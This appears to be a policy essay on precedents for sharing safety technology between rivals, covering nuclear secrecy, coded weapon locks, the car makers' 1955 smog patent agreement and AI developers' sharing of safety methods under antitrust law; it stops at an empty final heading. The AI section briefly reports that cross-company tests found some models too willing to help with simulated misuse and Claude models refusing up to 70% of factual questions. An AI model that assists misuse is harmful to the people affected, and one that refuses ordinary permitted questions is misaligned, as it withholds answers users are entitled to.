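Physicists kept nuclear secrets before any law required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible restrictions on AI research, recounts that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led colleagues in withholding results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. The most important was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as the material that slows neutrons in a reactor and so keeps the chain reaction going. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. They might have found their mistake if they had read the American paper.

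Congress made such secrecy compulsory after the war. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) protects "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. This information is secret by default, and officials decide only what to release. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has produced Restricted Data, and could go to prison for passing it on with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

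It is hard to say how much the rule achieved. It did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949 after spies inside the American programme had reported on it. Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive to make and can be monitored by inspectors. Controls on those materials probably did more than secrecy about designs to slow the spread of weapons.

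### Compulsory licences for civilian nuclear patents

Patents were unsuitable for a secret field because the Patent Office publishes them. The 1946 Act therefore revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making bomb material, and banned new ones. According to *Patents and Atomic Energy*, a law review article on the Act, some critics vaguely favoured permanently secret patents instead. Congress never seriously considered the idea, which would have caused confusion as soon as anyone sued over a patent the public could not read.

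Owners who lost their patents could claim compensation from a special board. *Incentives & Awards*, a collection of government papers on nuclear patents from about 1976, reports that the board had 38 cases in thirty years. The government settled four claims for less than $1 million in total, over inventions that contributed to billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and limited the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in weapons. Secrecy had by then restricted classified information to a few contractors, many of which had gained their experience largely at public expense. Congress feared that these contractors would use patents to keep everyone else out. President Eisenhower had asked for compulsory licensing for a limited period, and hoped five years would be enough.

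The resulting provision, section 153, is still in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It let a company doing authorised nuclear work apply for a licence to a patent if the owner would not offer reasonable terms. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to hold a hearing within 60 days. To grant the licence, it had to find that the invention was "of primary importance" to both atomic energy and the applicant's work, and that this work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act. The owner received a reasonable royalty, which the Commission set if the parties could not agree, but could not ask a court to stop the licensee. The Commission could also open an important patent to licensing on its own initiative. The power at first covered only patents applied for before September 1959. Congress extended the deadline four times, finally to September 1979.

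In 1959 the Commission told Congress that it had never used its power under section 153 and that nobody had asked it to. Representative Chet Holifield concluded that either the section was impractical or nobody had invented anything important enough. The Commission still had not used the power by 1964. It had less need for it because it owned about 3,300 patents and had issued more than a thousand licences on them. One of its officials, Roland Anderson, said he knew of no company that had refused to license a private patent. The Commission argued that the existence of the power might prevent abuses. That is possible, but nothing in its testimony shows a patent owner changing its terms because of section 153. Wright-Martin, by contrast, changed its terms in 1917 when Congress threatened to buy its patent by force.

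Two companies later applied for licences. By September 1969 the Picker Corporation had asked for one on a camera that makes medical images from gamma rays. Its rival Nuclear-Chicago, which held exclusive commercial rights, had sued Picker and wanted a royalty of $7,500 on each $50,000 camera. Nuclear-Chicago itself paid the inventor $750, and Picker had offered $1,500. In 1975 Hewlett-Packard applied for a licence on a detector for chemical analysis after an appeals court found that it had infringed the patent. The patent's owner had licensed five other firms at $40 a device, and Hewlett-Packard wanted the same rate.

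It is not clear how either application ended. The Commission granted no compulsory licence in the first ten years of section 153, but the government may have granted one later. In each dispute, an equipment maker was trying to escape a patent suit. Neither had much to do with the monopoly over nuclear power that Congress had feared.

### The *Progressive* case

The main court test of the secrecy rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to print his article and sent the Energy Department a copy to check. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite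 it. The magazine refused, and in March the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that the information was secret even if Morland had worked it out himself, and even if the separate pieces were already public. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, which would take a large industrial effort, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage its freedom of speech, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

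The government then had trouble showing that the information was still secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and Judge Warren kept the injunction in place. That summer a California computer programmer named Charles Hansen wrote his own account of how the bomb worked in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The government got a court order against one of them, a student paper in Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The next day the government announced that it would drop its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

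The injunction delayed one article by about half a year. It could not stop other people from finding the same answer, and the publicity gave them a reason to look. The suit also confirmed to readers that Morland's account was broadly right, which he could not be sure of himself because he had pieced it together from hints. A government that sued to keep an AI technique secret would likewise confirm that the technique works.

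An appeals court heard arguments a few days before the government withdrew, but it never ruled. The only decision is therefore a trial judge's provisional order, which concerned a weapon that could kill millions and does not bind other courts. No higher court has decided whether the government may suppress research that a private person produced without classified information. The rule remains in the statute, and Mark and Scher treat it as a precedent for classifying AI research, though they expect courts to presume any such restriction unconstitutional.

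### Telling the Soviet Union about the locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The soldiers who guard a weapon do not need the code, so a thief, a rebellious officer or an ally who seizes the weapon cannot simply use it. This mattered because the United States kept many of its weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found a single American soldier guarding armed allied aircraft. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe.

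American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. If a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, it would do as much damage to an American city as one fired on orders, and the United States might retaliate before learning that Moscow had not ordered the launch. A lock on a Soviet weapon therefore protected Americans without making the weapon more powerful or accurate. The locks did carry some risk, because a government that trusts them may keep more weapons in the field or closer to readiness.

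In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech on arms control. American scientists reportedly also raised the idea with Soviet colleagues at informal meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) states that the United States shared "basic designs" and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The detailed engineering stayed secret. The Soviet Union developed its own locks and put them on its weapons, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

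### Why later locks were harder to share

Bucknall and colleagues take this case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied nuclear safety assistance between rivals in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Countries have an interest in preventing accidents with each other's weapons, yet they sometimes refuse to help. Ding explains this by the complexity of the technology. A country can describe a simple safety device in a speech, but engineers can pass on the know-how for a complex one only by working closely together, which may reveal things their governments want to keep secret. Help with complex devices therefore depends on trust between the two countries' experts, even when both governments want it.

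The locks became more complicated after the 1960s. Engineers placed them deep inside the warhead, so that a thief could not bypass the lock without ruining the weapon. To help another country do this, American engineers would have to know how its warheads are built, and their advice could reveal how American ones work. The recipient would be showing the United States where its weapons are vulnerable. It would also have to trust that the American lock contained no hidden switch that could disable its weapons in a war.

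After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, providing training and equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The government had also debated providing locks that prevent unauthorised use of the weapons, but decided against it. Its lawyers thought that American law and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-armed state, barred this. Officials also feared revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan suspected that the Americans might build in a secret way to disable its warheads, and did not want to show them its designs. It said it had developed its own locks.

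The two sides could agree on fences and detectors because these worked without anyone opening a warhead. Cooperation with Russia in the 1990s went much further. American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on securing plutonium and uranium. The Soviet collapse gave them an unusual opportunity, because it left Russia short of money and both governments afraid of theft. The personal ties they built also made more sensitive work possible. That same decade, the United States declined to share its nuclear weapon locks with China, with which it had no comparable relationship.

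Cooperation on nuclear security is easier to keep than to rebuild. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry between the two countries has since derailed their official work on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but only unofficially.

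Sharing just the idea of a lock avoids most of these difficulties but achieves less. The country that shares the idea cannot check whether its rival has installed a lock, or whether the lock works. The Soviet Union had skilled weapons engineers and could fill in the details itself. A country with less experience might most need the details, which are what the donor is least willing to share.

### What AI rivals could share

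RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. It argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but must take care not to advance Chinese AI capabilities. It therefore considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents.

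Bucknall and colleagues think some technical work would also be suitable. They considered four areas and four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software. They rated the risks as follows.

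| Area of work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

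Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A method for checking this does not make the system more capable, but it can expose secrets, since inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware or security. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, handled a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. A country might also worry that its partner had built in a way to fake compliance, much as Pakistan worried about a hidden switch. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them, a remedy that was not available for warheads.

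Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model from theft. They mostly contain what all parties already know. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, which a partner could use for other purposes. Simple testing software carries less risk than a shared computing centre.

Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves. Some, such as tests for false or biased answers, are harmless to share. But a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge that a government wants to protect. Testers also look for ways to get the best possible performance from a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own systems.

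Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and rated only the risks. They left the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work, which matters because the safest area may also be one of the least useful. They rated protocols low-risk largely because nobody learns much from them. McNaughton, by contrast, offered the Soviet Union a specific way to make its weapons safer when he described the locks.

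The four areas also do not include methods for training a model to behave as intended. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some of these methods also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But they say a country could share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without permission, if it lowered the risk to everyone and revealed nothing sensitive.

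As with the locks, a country might tell a rival that an AI safety technique exists and what it achieves without sharing the details. This would be harder with some AI techniques, because knowing the idea can be almost enough to use them. For example, testers use the method of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. Anyone who hears of the method can use it at once, whereas the Soviet Union still had to design and build its own locks.

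## Car makers and the sharing of pollution controls

Pollution controls on cars resemble safety methods in that the buyer pays for them but other people get most of the benefit. Motor vehicles produced 67.3 million of the 86.8 million tons of carbon monoxide released in the United States each year, according to Public Health Service figures in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). They also produced more than half of the hydrocarbons, which help to form smog. From 1955, the American car makers shared their emission-control patents with one another royalty-free. In 1969, the government charged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing and to delay the controls.

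### The agreement of 1955

By the early 1950s cars were known to be a major cause of smog, and the public wanted the manufacturers to act. On 1 July 1955 the manufacturers signed a cross-licence, which let them use one another's patents. Their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, ran it. The industry was used to such arrangements. According to Bittlingmayer, the lawyer W. Benton Crisp modelled his proposal for the 1917 aircraft patent pool on a cross-licence among car makers.

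Unlike the aircraft pool, the smog agreement also covered know-how. Federal judge Manuel Real (1973) quoted the companies' promise to exchange "all technical data and other information" about the licensed devices through a committee of the association (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*). The companies also agreed not to publish their development work or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented.

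The car makers exchanged a lot of information. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) takes more than twenty pages to list the technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged in the two years before October 1969. General Motors described a charcoal canister that trapped fuel vapour, and Ford described a ceramic reactor for cleaning exhaust gases. Toyota and Nissan also contributed reports. Some of the panels that compared devices also prepared comments on California's proposed rules, so the same meetings covered both what the industry could build and what it would tell regulators.

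### The charge of delay

The Justice Department first put the matter to a grand jury, which sat for eighteen months without indicting anyone. On 10 January 1969 the department brought a civil suit against the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It charged that since 1953 they had conspired to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing and installing pollution controls and to stop competing for other people's patents on them.

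As in the aircraft pool, companies that shared their inventions for free had less to gain by being first and less to lose by falling behind. The smog agreement also let a company's rivals veto its announcement of a new device, so it could not freely advertise a lead. If every maker waited, regulators could not point to one company's cars as proof that the others could do better.

Fifteen states later sued on largely the same facts. Their complaint, the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleges that the companies twice delayed controls on "blow-by", the gases that leak past an engine's pistons into the crankcase. General Motors had developed a device that sent these gases back into the engine to be burned. The states alleged that in 1961 the companies agreed to keep it off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could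 have fitted it to the 1962 models and some were willing to. The companies then allegedly delayed an improved version that California intended to require.

Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, a news report on the federal suit, put the device's cost to the buyer at $5 to $10, a small part of the price of a car. At the 1966 output of 8.6 million cars, that comes to between $43 million and $86 million a year, a large sum for the industry.

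The third alleged delay concerned exhaust controls. California law required them once the state had approved at least two devices, and in 1964 the state approved several from outside suppliers. Car executives had said it would be technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. According to the government, the car makers managed to do so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

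The agreement may also have discouraged those outsiders. The states alleged that the car makers appraised outside patents jointly and insisted that an inventor who licensed a patent to one of them offer the others equally good terms. These practices would have kept inventors from getting a better price by making the car makers bid against each other.

### The decree of 1969 and its relaxation

The companies settled after eight months of negotiation without admitting anything. Attorney General John Mitchell said that continuing the suit might take ten years and would delay efforts to get the companies working on the problem. The court entered the settlement as a consent decree on 29 October 1969.

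The decree stopped the companies from sharing future inventions but forced them to share existing ones more widely. They had to leave the 1955 agreement within 120 days and grant royalty-free licences on the patents already in it to anyone who asked. The association had to open its recent technical reports to outsiders. In return, the outsiders had to offer the companies licences, at a reasonable royalty, on any later patents that drew on the shared material.

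The decree banned the companies from exchanging confidential information about applied research, so each had to look for its own way to control emissions. They could still share testing and measurement methods, test results on devices close to production, and basic research on the causes and effects of emissions.

Two of the restrictions, on exchanging information and on making joint statements to regulators, were due to lapse after ten years unless the government asked to extend them. In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the companies not to renew them, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set the deal aside because the department had skipped the legal steps for changing a decree, which included explaining the change and inviting public comment. The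 court approved a new version in November 1982, which would expire after five years.

| Subject | Decree of 1969 | Version of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to delay installation | Banned | Banned |
| Exchanging confidential applied research | Banned | No longer banned, and lawful joint research expressly allowed |
| Cross-licensing future patents | Banned | Allowed, with a copy of the agreement to the Justice Department |
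| Joint statements to regulators on the companies' ability to comply | Banned without the regulator's permission | Allowed |
| Patents from the 1955 agreement | Free licence to anyone | Free licence to anyone |

By then, antitrust officials had become friendlier to shared patents in general. *Blunt Machetes in the Patent Thicket* (Clarkson and Newberg, 2017) recounts that the Justice Department won a series of cases against patent pools before 1970 and then drew up a watch list of nine suspect licensing practices. In the early 1980s, the department began to doubt the theory behind that list. The paper argues that courts had often broken up useful pools without examining how the patents were related. The government brought the 1969 suit while officials were still hostile to patent pools, so the suit is only weak evidence that the agreement did harm.

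### The case for the agreement

Bittlingmayer defended the smog agreement in a separate study, *The Application of the Sherman Act to the Smog Patent Agreement*, which he cites for an example of companies claiming that patent protection had stifled the exchange of technical ideas. Although patents are supposed to reward disclosure, a company may keep a discovery quiet if it fears that a rival will spot something patentable in it that the company missed. If all the companies have agreed to share patents, they can talk freely.

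His general case for free sharing also fits the car makers. Companies with overlapping patents can spend heavily on lawsuits over ownership, which a free cross-licence avoids. Because no royalties change hands, the agreement is also unlikely to be a cover for price fixing, as long as it does not restrict prices or output in some other way. On this view, the car makers avoided patent disputes and each could adopt whatever worked best. General Motors invented the blow-by device, for example, and all makers used it for free from the 1963 models onward.

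The companies made much the same argument to Judge Real, saying that without cooperation they might have had many more failures. He called the results of their joint work "less than spectacular" and found that some companies had used the agreement for selfish ends, but he held that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself. The evidence included Chrysler's insistence on modifying the engine rather than adding a device, so the companies had not all settled on one technical approach.

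Judge Real never decided whether the companies had agreed to delay. The states and cities had stopped trying to prove a specific delay in developing controls or a plot to keep outside manufacturers from making them. They argued that the companies had delayed installing devices that were ready or nearly so. Real assumed this was true but dismissed the claims because they sought to make the companies refit old cars at their own expense. He ruled that antitrust law could restore competition but could not make a company clean up pollution.

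### What would settle the question

Both readings could be partly right. Free licences would help a good device spread once someone had decided to use it, while an agreement on installation dates would delay that decision. Bittlingmayer's argument supports the licences, but not coordination between competitors on dates or limits on one another's publicity. If the companies did agree on dates, that probably did more harm than the free licences.

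The best evidence would be the companies' engineering records. These could show when each device was ready, which companies wanted to install it and whether the others talked them out of it. The grand jury gathered a great deal of such material. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, explains that the Justice Department was to keep it and that people suing the companies could subpoena it if they showed good cause.

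A comparison with companies outside the agreement would also help. If outside suppliers with smaller budgets repeatedly developed controls first, the car makers were probably holding back. The exhaust devices of 1964 suggest this, though a supplier that sells only pollution controls has a stronger reason to hurry than a company that sells cars.

Comparing the years before and after the 1969 decree is less useful, because Congress passed much stricter emission rules fourteen months later, in December 1970. By 1973 the plaintiffs themselves said the companies were "competing like crazy", but either the decree or the new rules could explain this.

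The agreement may also have removed little incentive in the 1950s. If buyers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust, a car maker had little reason to be first, even with an exclusive patent. Once compulsory controls became likely, a company that owned the patent on a required device could have collected a royalty on every car. Free sharing would therefore have weakened incentives most from about 1960, when California began preparing to require controls.

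### Deadlines that did not depend on feasibility

California's early rules had mixed results. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of emission rules up to 1969, describes a programme with many problems that achieved less than its supporters had hoped. The state responded by tightening its standards, which later became the basis for federal ones.

A regulator that requires only what is feasible depends on companies for much of its information. The companies can keep the standard low by jointly claiming that nothing better will work, which is why the decree restricted their joint statements. Senator Edmund Muskie's 1970 bill dealt with the problem differently. He explained in the Senate debate that the car makers' deadlines were based on public health, not on what officials found technically and economically feasible (Congressional Record, 1970).

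The law Congress passed that December required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons starting with the 1975 models. The companies won postponements, and new cars did not meet the original limits for those two pollutants until the early 1980s. Even so, most American 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. General Motors and Ford had publicly discussed using converters with unleaded fuel in May 1969, so the basic technique was known before the law. The deadline gave the companies a reason to make it work in millions of cars.

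### Compulsory licences under section 308

A strict standard can give one company power over the rest if it holds the only patent that meets it. Congress therefore included a compulsory licence in the 1970 law, now section 308 of the Clean Air Act. Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 7608*, all of these conditions must hold:

- Someone needs the patent to comply with the Act's standards for new industrial plants, hazardous pollutants or new vehicles.
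- The patent is in use, or its owner intends it for public or commercial use, and it is not otherwise reasonably available.
- There is no reasonable alternative way to comply.
- The lack of a licence may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies to the Attorney General, who decides whether the conditions hold. If they do, the Attorney General may certify this to a federal district court, which may, after a hearing, order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms. The eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), the EPA's rule on the procedure, lets a company that must meet one of the standards petition the agency to apply. J. J. Keller (2022), a publisher of compliance guides, explains that the company must first have made reasonable efforts to get a licence from the owner, and that each application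 can cover only one patent.

The Senate's original bill proposed a broader power that also covered trade secrets and know-how. Senator Howard Baker objected that making every industry disclose everything it knew would be unworkable, and the Senate accepted his amendment limiting the duty to know-how that was in commercial or public use, or intended for it. The final law dropped know-how altogether, so a company with a licence for a catalyst could still have struggled to make one, as American chemical firms did with their German patents.

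Section 308 seems to have gone unused. There is no well-known case of a court ordering a licence under it, and the EPA issued its rule on petitions only in December 1994, 24 years after Congress created the power. The requirement that no reasonable alternative exists is probably hard to meet, because an emission standard limits what comes out of the exhaust pipe and lets the manufacturer choose the method. A company that cannot use one patent can often meet the standard another way. The power may have encouraged some patent owners to license voluntarily, but there is no good evidence that it did.

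### How a standard changes the effect of sharing

Suppose four companies each sell a million cars a year and buyers will not pay for cleaner air. Without a standard, a company gains nothing by spending $20 million on a better pollution control, whether or not it has to share the control. Now suppose a standard requires a control, and the existing one costs $50 a car. For $20 million, one company could develop a version that costs $40.

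If it has to share the new version free, all four companies save $10 a car. Competition may then push prices down by the same $10, leaving the inventor with nothing to cover its research. If its rivals instead pay a royalty of $4 a car, their costs fall by only $6, and prices may fall by about that much. The inventor keeps $4 on each of its own cars and collects $4 on each of theirs:

$4 × 1 million + $4 × 3 million = $16 million a year

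It recovers its research costs in about fifteen months, and every company can use the cheaper control.

The standard makes the invention worth paying for, and the royalty lets the inventor keep part of its value. The 1955 agreement began with neither a standard nor a royalty. Judge Real gave some credence to the theory that industry works enthusiastically on such problems only when the government adds a profit motive. A duty to share safety inventions is therefore more likely to work if companies also have to meet a demanding performance standard and the inventor gets paid. Even then, the government has to stop companies from agreeing on how fast to improve.

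## Sharing AI safety methods between competing companies

The car makers' 1955 agreement committed every member to share its pollution controls. Frontier developers have made no comparable commitment to share safety methods. Each decides what to publish or exchange, and its rivals pay nothing for what it shares.

### What companies share and what they keep

Developers share safety methods mostly by publishing papers on how they train and test models, and they sometimes release the tools as well. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, a free program that any rival can run on its own models. It has one AI model hold many simulated conversations with another to look for bad behaviour.

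In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the motive for sharing a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety innovations once someone publishes them, and they copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He is describing his own firm's influence, but the incentive is believable. However, it rewards a company for being known to have a good method, and a company can gain that reputation with a paper that leaves out the hard parts.

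Companies also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company learned about faults its own tests might have missed, without having to reveal to the other how it trained its models.

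A third channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by supporters of a bill to permit more cooperation, points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the forum.

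Companies withhold much of what a rival would need to reproduce a result. They rarely release their training data, the full order and settings of their training stages, or accounts of failed attempts. Know-how leaves the company only when the staff who have it leave. A paper can truthfully report that a method works and still omit a step that took six months to get right, much as BASF's patents omitted its catalysts.

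In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made a set of eight promises to the White House, which included sharing information about AI risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no tests based on those promises. Four of the tests cover information sharing: whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with governments, whether it had a forum for doing so, and whether that forum passed on information about risks. Across all eight promises, the average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

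These scores cover only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and most of the promises did not require public disclosure. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its promises without disclosing that it had. The four tests on information sharing also measure only whether sharing takes place, so a company could probably pass most of them by belonging to the forum, even if no rival had ever received a usable method.

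### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Private plaintiffs can also sue and recover three times their losses.

Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but getting one often takes months. The article's best evidence is testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a developer trains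 a new model on the answers of another developer's model. He testified that antitrust worries had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

A company that publishes a method makes no agreement with anyone, so it runs little antitrust risk. Antitrust law therefore does not explain why a developer leaves a method out of its papers. The law matters more for methods too sensitive to publish, which companies would have to exchange in private, and most for agreements to slow down development.

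The public dispute has been mainly about slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, and that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver, and Europe has nobody who could grant one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed to admit evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

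Both men could be right, because a company can improve its own safety or publish a method without permission, while an agreement with rivals to delay new models is legally risky. Four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, which made subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust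 law generally protects such requests.

Some members of Congress had begun work on an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then introduced a separate bill on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties in the House (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

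The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, data and staff, to deal with any of six listed risks. These include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. A company receiving help would need internal controls to limit other uses of that help.

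The bill would therefore allow a developer to pass on know-how by lending engineers to a rival, but would not require this. Its protection would be least certain for methods that improve a product's performance as well as its safety. If a safety method also made the recipient's model better at coding, the companies might struggle to prove that safety was their only substantial purpose.

Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which matches the charge against the car makers. Another thought that agencies could correct guidance more easily than Congress could correct a statute. Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call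 the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. An agreed slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead.

Just Security notes that guidance would not stop private lawsuits. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about cyberattacks, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed a statute the following year. That is a good argument for a narrow exemption covering the exchange of safety methods, but a much weaker one for exempting agreed delays. The two kinds of cooperation pose different dangers to competition, and Congress could limit the exemption to exchanging safety methods.

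### What the law already requires

Several laws make developers disclose something about safety.

| Rule | When it applies | What a large developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The public gets the framework and model reports; the state's emergency office gets the rest |
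| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public gets the framework; a state office gets the incident reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with some summaries for the public |

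All three require developers to report on safety, but none requires them to transfer a method. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but lets it redact trade secrets from what it publishes. A framework might state that the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second model to check their answers. A rival would learn that the company does this, but not how to do it equally well.

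The European rules come closest to transferring safety methods between companies. The code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and companies that follow it describe their safeguards to the AI Office in some detail. The office may hold descriptions of several competitors' methods, but the Act requires it to protect their trade secrets, so it cannot pass those methods on.

Recent American proposals also focus on oversight. A House bill from July would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In November, Amodei proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and the general pace of progress. Under these proposals, a company with a better safety method could still keep it to itself.

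### Releasing small models instead of methods

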